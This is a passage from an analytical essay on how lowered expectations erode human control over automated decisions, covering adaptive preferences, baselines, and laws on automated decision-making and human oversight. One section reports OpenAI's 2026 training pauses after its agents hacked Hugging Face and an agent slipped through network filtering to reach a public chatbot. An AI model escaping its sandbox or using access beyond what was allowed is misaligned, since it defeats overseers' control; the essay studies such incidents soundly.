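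Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. The government put down the Luddites and the Swing rioters, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters did win a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. But they struck while studios still needed human writers, so their success is also compatible with the view that workers lose their leverage once employers can do without them.

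Whether the checks on further automation hold could therefore depend on when people object. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in that model would have the least reason to complain when they had the most leverage. The best answer to this is for people to anticipate the collapse, and Americans' growing worry about jobs suggests that some already do.

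There is good evidence that visible job losses cause unrest. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the Swing Riots were more common in parishes where farmers had adopted threshing machines, and that the effect was weaker where labourers could find other work. But people who have lost their jobs may ask for money rather than influence. A government could end the protests by giving everyone a generous income, which would make people content but leave them with the shifted burden described above.

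Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that the loss of human influence would be global. He grants that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order. The two sides disagree mostly about whether resistance would be early and strong enough, and neither has measured that.

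### Slow losses and sudden shocks

The illustrative equations treat sudden and slow losses alike, but the two would have different effects if people protested only above some threshold. Suppose people compare their influence with its average over the last ten years, and protest only when it is more than 15 points below that average. If they lose 20 points overnight, the gap starts at 20 points and takes two and a half years to shrink to 15, which gives them time to organise. If they instead lose 2 points a year for ten years, the gap never exceeds 10 points and nobody protests.

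A shock is also visible to everyone at once and often has an obvious culprit. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938 and required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Historians remember that disaster partly because a law followed it, so it is weak evidence of how often shocks lead to correction. Shocks can also speed up automation, as the lift operators' strike of 1945 reportedly did. Slow damage can also lead to correction, since governments restricted smoking after decades of research had shown its harm, without any single disaster.

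### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI tightened its standards twice in 2026, each time after an incident. In August it disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its AI agents had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy, requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even one the company doesn't plan to release. So in pausing training, OpenAI was at least partly applying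 a standard it had already written.

The second pause is a clearer case of a shock. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that when training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had barred internet access for all frontier training. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents,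 apparently after the Hugging Face hack prompted a review that many smaller incidents had not.

This is evidence that a company can respond to a failure by raising its standard instead of getting used to it, but it is not evidence about the public. OpenAI acted on what it knew about its own systems, without needing voters or customers to complain first. Its executives may have feared a public outcry or new regulation, but that would only show what they thought people would tolerate. The standard also concerned whether models could escape their test environment, not how many decisions humans should make. A company can get stricter about preventing escapes while handing over more decisions, and OpenAI was training its most capable models again within two weeks.

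### What would show the loop to be weak

The clearest sign that the second link does not hold would be expectations that fall while resistance stays the same. Suppose a benefits agency automates its decisions and claimants gradually come to expect less human involvement. Researchers would need to audit a random sample of refusals and find out what share of wrongly refused claimants appealed, because the total number of appeals could fall just because better software made fewer mistakes. If 20% of wrongly refused claimants appealed before automation and 20% still did ten years later, lower expectations would not have made them more passive.

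Resistance could also fall without speeding up automation. If agencies in states with few appeals automated no faster than similar agencies in states with many, cost or competition would probably be determining how fast they automate. If the loop is real, expectations should fall first, then objections, and automation should speed up afterwards. If automation speeds up first and expectations only ever fall afterwards, lower expectations are a result of the loss of influence, not a cause of it.

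## When a lowered expectation is a mistake and when it is a reasonable revision

Even if lower expectations speed up automation, that is a problem only when people were wrong to lower them. A woman who no longer expects a human to sort her post has probably lost nothing, but a defendant who no longer expects a human judge may have lost a great deal, even if both say in a survey that they are content.

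### Reasons to expect less

Algorithms sometimes make better decisions than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that decides which defendants wait for trial in jail. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 25% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in missed dates. If that holds outside the simulation, many defendants have good reason to want the algorithm, though it would give them a better outcome without giving them more influence over the decision.

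People may also want to spend their attention on something else. Someone who lets software manage her pension can use the time she saves to campaign for a new school, and may have more influence over what she cares about as a result. *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference as harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. But many people want help without giving up the decision. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

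The old arrangement may also have been bad. Until Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, an American bank could refuse a woman a loan because of her sex, or insist on her husband's signature. Humans made all these decisions, so a chart of human involvement in lending would put 1970 near the top. But that influence belonged to the loan officers and the customers they favoured. A woman they turned away had little influence to lose. This is a reason to change who decides and by what rules, but only sometimes a reason to use software, which can learn the old bias from past decisions.

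### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes hanging out of reach and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) calls it adaptive preference formation when people stop wanting something because they cannot have it. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping him away from them. Keeping him away would do him no harm if all that mattered was whether people get what they want.

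Wanting less can be sensible. The preface to a later edition of Elster's book contrasts a Buddhist, who works at wanting less, with the fox, whose desires change "behind his back". The preface also points out that if people's desires adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. Likewise, if people came to accept any level of human influence within a few years, a survey showing that they accept today's level would be no argument for keeping it.

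The economist Amartya Sen used the idea of adaptive preferences to explain why happiness is a bad measure of how well poor people are doing. A person who is hungry, ill and homeless may still report being happy if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in Ingrid Robeyns, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, LibreTexts). In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. Her list of central capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do or be, includes many that women have often not wanted for themselves.

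Nussbaum limits the paternalism in this by asking governments to provide the options without making anyone use them. A benefits agency could do the same by offering every claimant a hearing with a person and letting those who don't want one accept the software's decision. But as Robeyns explains, people who have adapted may believe that an option is not really open to them, and observers may then mistake their failure to use it for a free choice.

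Nobody in the fable profits when the fox changes his mind, but a company that sells AI agents may profit when its customers want less say. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate could pursue the goal a person gave it, and give her what she asked for each time, while gradually making her less able to change that goal. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system shapes what people want, giving them what they seem to want shapes them instead of serving them.

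It is less clear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey that followed British people born in 1970. Among those who could stay in full-time education at 16, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to. But Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the idea in research on poorer countries.

### Taking people at their word

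If critics can dismiss any preference as adaptive, they can ignore whatever people tell them. Khader (2011) therefore defines the term narrowly in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. A preference counts as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a basically decent life, the person formed it in conditions that made such a life difficult, and there is reason to think she might change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader writes about poor and oppressed women in the global South, and she wants institutions to work out with these women what should change.

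She describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and each could easily happen with automation:

- They take the best choice in a bad situation for a real preference. A claimant who doesn't appeal may simply be unable to wait months for an answer.
- They overlook a trade-off. A man who accepts the software's decision because it comes before his rent is due may still value a hearing.
- They confuse a different life with a deprived one. A retired couple who let an AI agent run their household may be living well, even if a campaigner for human control would hate it.

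In her review of the book, the philosopher Ann Cudd asks why a preference should be called adaptive when it is only a sensible choice under bad conditions. The distinction affects the remedy, because the man with the rent to pay needs a faster hearing and doesn't need to be persuaded to think differently about hearings.

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. He distinguishes good ones from bad ones by the person's own appraisal. Suppose a violinist injures her hand and comes to love conducting. On this view, if she stands by her new preference after thinking it over, it needs no correction. This test respects people more than an outsider's verdict does, but a person's appraisal may also have adapted to her circumstances.

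### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask when people come to expect less human control:

1. Did they know the earlier state? If not, their acceptance may be generational or personal amnesia.
2. Did they have a real alternative? If not, they may be in the fox's position.
3. Would they choose the same after seeing both? This is close to Bruckner's test, but the person has to experience the alternative as well as think about it.
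4. Can they reverse the change? *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* counts being able to leave, and to revise one's aims, as part of what matters, whatever else people get.
5. Do the people who bear the cost agree? Those who save money or time are often a different group.

If people's acceptance of a change fails a test, it is weak evidence that the change was good, but the failure does not show that the change was bad. For example, hardly anyone alive has relied on a horse for transport, but most people are still right to prefer the bus.

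The third test is the hardest to carry out, because asking people to choose can change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people value an option more after they have chosen it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Wording also affects preferences. People like a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent.

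Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral choices become simpler as they make more of them. They may have worked out what matters to them, or they may have stopped considering all the information. Either could be true of a claimant who stops mentioning hearings in a yearly survey.

An agency could avoid some of these problems by assigning the order at random. Half the claimants would get a human decision one year and a software decision the next, and the other half would get the reverse. Habit would be the obvious explanation if each half preferred the kind of decision it had last, but an unlikely one if both halves preferred the same kind.

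### A lift passenger and a benefit claimant

Most people who ride in a lift without an operator fail the first test, because they have never ridden with one. This is easy to fix, because anyone can learn in a minute what an operator did. The result of the second test is mixed. A few expensive apartment buildings still employ operators, but for most people the only alternative is the stairs, which are impractical for reaching high floors.

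Even so, passengers still control where the lift goes, so there is little reason to think they would choose differently after trying lifts with and without an operator. The change is also reversible, because a landlord whose tenants missed the operator could hire one. The operators lost the most from the change and had not agreed to it. That may have given them a claim to compensation or retraining, but it does not make passengers wrong to be happy without them.

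Claimants do much worse on the tests when software cuts their benefits. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon of Brighton, Michigan, who lost her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, because of an error in the state's benefits system in 2025. She was eligible, but she pushed back for months before the state reversed the decision. Noon is a "tech-savvy" former bank manager, but she still wanted to give up several times.

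If she had given up, the records would have shown a refusal that nobody overturned, and it would have looked as if she had accepted it. She also could not take her application to a rival Medicaid office.

Claimants may be unable to find out how the new system works, let alone compare it with the old one. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the federal agency that runs Medicare, the insurance programme mainly for older people. EFF (2026) says it sought records about a programme in several states that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care. Patients are unlikely to know more about this programme than EFF, which had to sue for the records.

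Majorities tend to forget the fifth test. Errors harm the claimants who are wrongly refused, while any savings go to the government and taxpayers. Most voters could approve of the system without ever depending on it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that democratic government requires people to be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures. Noon could challenge hers, and the state corrected it. Whether Michigan could also reverse the whole arrangement depends on whether it still has enough staff who can decide cases without the system.

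Noon's case doesn't show that human caseworkers made fewer mistakes. A claimant could reasonably prefer software that paid valid claims within a day, especially if a human read every refusal before it went out.

### Which year to measure from

The first test is whether people know the earlier state, but someone has to choose which earlier state counts. Daniel Pauly admits that this choice is partly arbitrary. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), he suggests 1880 as a reference for restoring the sea, because the first trawler to burn fossil fuel began work around England then. His own reconstruction of the world's catches starts in 1950, when most countries had not yet industrialised their fishing. The writer George Monbiot objects that even 1880 may be too late, given the abundance that the first Europeans in North America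 described.

An arbitrary baseline can still be a bad one. Pauly calls it "ludicrous" that the United States usually rebuilds its fish stocks to the level of the 1980s, when fishing had already exhausted some of them. A single year can also be a misleading baseline if conditions vary a lot. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (*Past Imperfect*, 2012) note that the number of steelhead trout spawning in southern California's best streams may have varied by up to five orders of magnitude from year to year. They add that the herds European settlers admired may sometimes have been unusually large, because Indigenous people had been hunting less in the decades before. A baseline of workers' influence from the 1950s, when American union membership was at its peak, might be just as unusual.

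The choice of baseline year can change the conclusion about whether claimants have gained or lost rights. In 1965 a human handled every American welfare case, but recipients had no constitutional right to a hearing before an office stopped their payments. The Supreme Court gave them that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it decided that people on disability benefits could lose their payments before a full hearing. Since 1965, then, human involvement has fallen and claimants' rights have grown, but disability claimants' rights may have shrunk since 1971. Researchers should therefore explain their choice of year and check whether their conclusion holds for other years.

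In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) ask whose history a baseline records. Starting a baseline at a particular date can imply that nothing before it matters. Colonists justified taking land by describing it as pristine wilderness, although Indigenous people had looked after it for thousands of years. Archives also preserve some people's stories and leave out other people's. A benefits agency's files, for example, contain officials' reasons for their decisions but nothing from people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

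One way to judge a lowered expectation is to ask whether the baseline should describe the past or state a right. A description of the past can show that something has changed, and roughly by how much. It can also prove that a level of human involvement is achievable, because somebody once achieved it. But it cannot show that the old level was good, just as Monbiot says of the sea that recognising a baseline is "itself not a policy".

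A right can demand something that has never existed. Much of Nussbaum's list had no historical baseline to support it, because many societies had never granted those things to women. Alagona and colleagues mention communities, many of them in poor countries, for whom restoring the land includes regaining their old rights to use it.

A right seems to be a better standard than past practice for judging how much human control is acceptable. The right to have someone read your case before you lose your income does not depend on how many clerks the office had in 1965. But the people who write and interpret rights may have become used to less human control, like everyone else. A record of past practice seems better for noticing change, and it gives people evidence to use when they argue about whether the change is acceptable.

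### Why reversibility matters most

People will sometimes lower the wrong expectations, so whether a change is worth making depends a good deal on whether they can notice a mistake and undo it. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of being right, in which case people gain 10 points a year for 20 years. It also has a 40% chance of being a mistake, in which case they lose 20 points a year over the same period unless they undo it. If they can't undo it, they should expect to lose 40 points overall, because the average loss of 160 is larger than the average gain of 120. If they can spot a mistake and undo it after two years, the average loss falls to 16 points, and they should expect to gain 104 overall.

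Reversibility also makes failures on the other tests less serious. People who didn't know the earlier state can learn about it and change their minds, and people who didn't agree to the losses can later persuade others to undo the change. Once the change is permanent, what they learn comes too late to help, and they have a strong motive to decide that what they lost wasn't worth having. Sen wrote that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire". People may therefore stop wanting what an irreversible change took away, which can remove the evidence that the change was a mistake.

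Something similar can happen to one person. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people who repeatedly act on values that are not their own may end up in circumstances that reflect those values, much as some people lose themselves in a relationship for decades. Someone who has let an AI system choose her career, city and friends can still switch it off, but she can't easily build the life she would have chosen herself.

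To return to human decisions, an agency needs legal permission and staff who can still do the work, and the public needs enough influence to insist on the change. Keeping those staff costs money every year, even if nobody ever needs them. Keeping lift operators in reserve would be a waste, since the worst likely result of wrongly automating lifts is some inconvenience while landlords hire and train new operators.

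The expense is easiest to justify for the institutions people use to correct mistakes elsewhere. Passengers who were wrong to give up the lift operator could complain, sue the landlord or vote for a law that brought operators back. But if people wrongly gave up their influence over courts and elections, they would lose the means of getting it back and of correcting their other mistakes.

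## Fixed standards for human control and whether fixed standards hold

People could protect their influence over courts and elections by writing down a minimum while they still care enough to insist on it. Such a minimum would be an absolute standard, the first of Meadows's two remedies for eroding goals. In the illustrative equations for human influence, a fixed standard stays at 100 by assumption, but governments can amend a real standard, postpone it or interpret it more loosely.

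### The parts of an absolute standard

A minimum wage shows what a standard needs if it is to stay where it is:

1. A quantity that people can measure, such as pay per hour.
2. A threshold, such as 12 euros.
3. A measurer who gains nothing by reporting a good result, such as a labour inspector.
4. A consequence for missing the threshold, such as back pay and a fine.
5. A rule that makes lowering the threshold hard and public, such as a vote in parliament.

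If the law only demanded "fair pay", judges would probably look at what other employers pay, and the standard would fall as wages fell. If employers measured working hours themselves, they could decide that setting up the shop before opening time is not work.

### A right to reach a person

Few laws on human control have all five parts. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service comes close. Companies may not use answering machines or similar systems as the only way to reach them. A customer can ask for a person at any point in a bot conversation, and companies must ensure that 95% of these requests reach a person in under three minutes on average (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The law covers basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, and large companies in other sectors. All covered companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026).

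The drafters thought about how companies might cheat. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person. Companies may not hang up on callers for waiting a long time, or close a complaint because its deadline has passed. Each year an accredited auditor checks that a company's figures are within 5% of the true values, and the company must publish the audit. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

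The rules still have gaps. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the audit and penalty rules do not apply to banks and insurers, which answer to their own supervisors. The phrase "95%, on average" is also ambiguous. If half of a company's callers wait one minute and half wait four, the average is two and a half minutes, but only half of them reach a person within three. The deadline also seems to have been extended before publication, since the preamble still gives companies six months to adapt and the binding text gives them twelve.

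A bigger problem is that the three-minute threshold measures how quickly customers reach a person, not what that person can do for them. A company could meet it with agents who can only read out what the software decided. The law requires a reasoned, non-generic reply to each complaint, but it sets no threshold for how often complaints must change the outcome.

### The European ban on purely automated decisions

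Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

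The reach of the EU's rule on "solely" automated decisions depends on how that word is interpreted. Joint guidance from European data protection authorities requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee glance at each one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Courts can therefore tighten a standard even while common practice is getting looser.

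Governments can also loosen a fixed standard. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to a Council of the EU (2026) note on the member states' negotiating mandate, the Commission said it did not intend to weaken protections. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions and that human intervention could become a formality.

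EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft left the change out. Their second, in April 2026, kept the first paragraph of the prohibition the same but loosened the exception for contracts. On a strict reading, automation is "necessary" for a contract only if no human could make the decision instead. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that companies would not have to meet this test. A lender with a hundred loan officers could then claim that it needed to refuse people automatically.

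None of this is law yet. The member states settled their position on 21 October, but Parliament has not, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Article 22 still applies unchanged a year after the Commission's proposal, and anyone who cares about it has had that time to object, which is the purpose of the fifth part of a standard.

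### What counts as meaningful in Britain

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has replaced it with new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software if they tell people about the decisions and let those people respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face a stricter rule. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

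The new law is clearer than the old one in defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so an employee's glance should not be enough to escape the rules. But ministers can make regulations that settle what counts as meaningful, and could use them to accept a single click or rule it out. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, which makes any change public, though members rarely reject them and cannot amend them.

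The intelligence services have a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could step in but never has would be enough to keep a decision out of that category, because the law requires only formal influence and nobody has to show that it is ever effective.

### Oversight under the AI Act

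Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For nearly all uses, the article does not specify how many outputs they must check or errors they must catch. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must generally confirm a match separately.

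These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force a week earlier postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

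Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a respectable reason for the delay. The technical standards that translate the law into working procedures were not ready, and companies can't easily comply with a duty that nobody has spelled out. Still, the EU moved a goal because people were not going to meet it. The delay also has a lasting effect. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt, unless their design changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities, and sixteen more months allow many more systems to qualify for this exemption. The same amendments also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026 (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

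The table sets out the parts of each law.

| Law | Threshold | Who measures | Maximum penalty | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision, with three exceptions | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | The EU's legislators |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | "Meaningful" involvement, with no figure | The UK's data protection regulator and courts | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Parliament, or ministers with its approval |
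| AI Act, Article 14 | "Effective" oversight, mostly with no figure | Mainly the companies themselves, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The EU's legislators |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | 95% of requests in three minutes | The company and an auditor it hires | Fines under consumer law | Spain's parliament |

The penalties are large, but the three laws covering the most serious decisions set no numerical minimum for human involvement.

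### Review that changes nothing

If a rule requires human review but sets no numerical minimum, an organisation can comply while its reviewers do less and less. Suppose an agency must have a person review every refusal. In the first year, each reviewer handles 20 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Five years later, each handles 400, or one every 72 seconds. The agency truthfully reports 100% human review in both years. If a claimant sues, the judge has to decide whether a 72-second review is "meaningful" and may well ask how long other agencies take. If they all take about a minute, a standard that looked absolute now depends on common practice.

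The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that the review was worth much to begin with. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 such policies require of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They miss the algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it they are often wrong. Having a person in the process also makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and lets the agency blame that person when the system fails. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to let the public examine the evidence.

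Records of real reviewers give him some support. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and did in about 0.6% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff disagreed with software that estimates the risk of reoffending about 3% of the time. The extra work of disagreeing may help explain such low rates. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, British immigration officials had to give written reasons when they rejected a recommendation from the Home Office's software, but not when they accepted one.

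A low rate of disagreement can also mean that the software is good. The important measure is the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch. Clerks changed 0.6% of the Polish score's results, so they could have caught every mistake if the score was wrong for one person in 200, but at most 12% of mistakes if it was wrong for one in 20. Finding the actual error rate requires an independent check of the cases.

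In an experiment published in 2024, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system that discriminated, and others got one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice. They were the kind of staff Article 14 relies on, but the cases were invented and no real applicant was affected.

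Green's conclusion is too sweeping if it covers every kind of review. The programmers who approved nearly all of an AI agent's individual steps often rejected its plans, so people can be much better at one form of oversight than another. But this difference supports his demand for evidence, because a legislature that requires "effective oversight" without testing any particular form of it doesn't know what it has required.

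### Four hours in an English emergency department

Numerical standards can slip too. In 2000 the government promised that by the end of 2004 no patient in England would spend more than four hours in an emergency department before being admitted, transferred or discharged. It later lowered the target to 98% of patients because doctors argued that a few need to stay longer for medical reasons.

| Period or deadline | Share of patients required within four hours | Result |
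|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 100%, later cut to 98% | Close to 98% |
| 2005 to mid-2010 | 98% | At or close to 98% |
| From mid-2010 | 95% | About 96% in 2012–13; last met in July 2015 |
| March 2024 (interim) | 76% | 74.2% |
| March 2025 (interim) | 78% | 75.0% |

The four-hour target worked at first. Hospitals that met it could earn extra money, and managers who failed could lose their jobs. Spending on the health service was also rising fast, so hospitals had the means to comply. There was some cheating. In 2003 the government judged hospitals on a single week in March, and many brought in extra staff for it. Later, suspiciously many patients left the department just before their four hours were up. Yet the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target cut waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced deaths among them by 14%.

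Eroding goals do not explain the first big cut in the threshold. The new government of 2010 lowered it to 95% while hospitals were meeting 98%, and gave clinical reasons. Performance then declined to about 96% within three years, as one would expect if managers aim for whatever the threshold is. But budgets had also tightened, and one can't tell from the figures how much of the decline came from that and how much from the lower threshold.

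The interim targets look more like a floating goal. The target for March 2025 was 78%, when hospitals had managed 74.2% the previous March. That was about 18% of the way from that result to the official 95%, which is equivalent to a mixed goal in Barlas and Yasarcan's model that gives the fixed standard a weight of about 0.18 and past performance the rest. After hospitals missed 78%, NHS England, which runs the service, set 78% again for March 2026 and then 82% for March 2027.

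Setting interim targets below the 95% standard may still be sensible. Staff in that model gave up on goals they could not reach, and a hospital at 75% has little reason to try to reach 95% by next spring. The interim targets have also risen or stayed level, whereas an eroding goal would fall. Because the government has kept the 95% standard, anyone can see that hospitals were 20 points short of it in March 2025. If it had replaced the standard with 78%, they would have been only three points short.

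### A deficit ceiling and a temperature

The US Congress tried a harsher penalty in the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985, which set a ceiling for the federal deficit that would fall from $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. Spending would be cut automatically if forecasts exceeded the ceiling by more than $10 billion. In 1987 Congress raised the ceilings and put off the balanced budget until 1993. It abandoned the scheme in the autumn of 1990. The deficit for that year was $221 billion, compared with an original ceiling of $36 billion and a revised one of $100 billion.

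The law tested the forecast deficit, so the government could comply by making an optimistic forecast, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out larger. A recession could also increase the deficit without anybody voting for it. Congress then limited the spending it approves each year, which it controls directly, and mostly kept to those limits until the budget went into surplus in 1998.

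The pre-industrial baseline for global temperature has held much better. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to keeping warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Scientists usually take the average for 1850–1900 as pre-industrial, and research groups in several countries independently calculate the warming since then. Weather services define "normal" as the average of the last three complete decades and update it every ten years. The current "normal", for 1991–2020, is about 0.9 °C above the 1850–1900 average. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55 °C above pre-industrial levels, which is only about 0.65 °C above "normal".

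A fixed baseline has kept the full extent of global warming visible, even though people stop remarking on unusual weather within a few years, but it hasn't stopped the warming. The Paris Agreement doesn't penalize countries that emit too much, and global carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2024.

### Why some held and others slipped

A standard can remain in force without being met, and the same feature can make it more likely to last but less likely to be met, or the reverse. Nobody saves money by moving the pre-industrial baseline, so it has stayed fixed. Missing the 95% target has had much milder consequences for English hospitals in recent years than missing the 98% target did in 2005, which may be why governments have been able to keep the 95% target for a decade without meeting it. Breaching the Gramm–Rudman ceilings could trigger real cuts, and the people who would have had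 to answer to voters for those cuts could raise the ceilings.

A penalty seems to work best when it falls on people who can't change the standard but have the means to meet it. English hospitals in the mid-2000s, for example, could not vote to lower the target but had money to hire staff. A standard does less when people lack the means to meet it, as with the outside norm in the simulations of the understaffed bank. This is a plausible reading, not an established rule, because it rests on a few prominent cases and much else changed in each of them.

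For an agency that decides benefit claims, a fixed standard for human control would mean a threshold that only parliament can lower, a penalty that the agency pays, and a budget for enough reviewers. The budget is the easiest part to forget, because a government that automates to save money will be reluctant to spend the savings on checking the software.

### Fixing the step or fixing the result

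A fixed standard can also outlast its usefulness. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but union agreements and state laws kept firemen on many American diesels for decades. The unions said a second person made trains safer. In 1963 a federal arbitration board decided railways could do without about 90% of the firemen on freight and yard engines. A law requiring a human signature on every benefit approval could become obsolete in the same way, delaying payments that nobody disputes, and claimants would be right to want it repealed.

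Legislators could avoid this by setting a standard for the result instead of the step. They might require that at least 80% of an agency's wrong refusals be corrected within a month. The number of successful appeals would be a poor substitute. Suppose an independent audit finds that 500 of 10,000 refusals were wrong and that appeals corrected 400 of them. The software then improves, so only 100 refusals are wrong and appeals correct 80. Successful appeals have fallen by four fifths, although people with a good case are as likely to win as before. Requiring a minimum number of successful appeals would penalize the agency for making fewer mistakes, while the 80% standard would give the same result in both years.

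The agency whose reviewers went from 24 minutes a case to 72 seconds would also have failed this standard if the quicker reviews let more mistakes through. If they didn't, there would be little reason to complain about the time.

But an agency could meet the 80% standard without any human involvement, by having a second AI system recheck every disputed refusal. That may satisfy people who only want the money they are owed, but not those who think the state should have to face the people it refuses. They would value a hearing whatever its effect on the error rate. A law could serve both groups by fixing the standard at 80% and giving a hearing to anyone who asks for one.

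The standard would then depend on what the auditors consider a wrong refusal. If they learned the job by studying the software's past decisions, they might come to see its usual way of deciding as correct and find fewer mistakes each year. The agency would stay above 80%, and nobody would see a reason in the figures to look closer.

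## Standards set by the best performance

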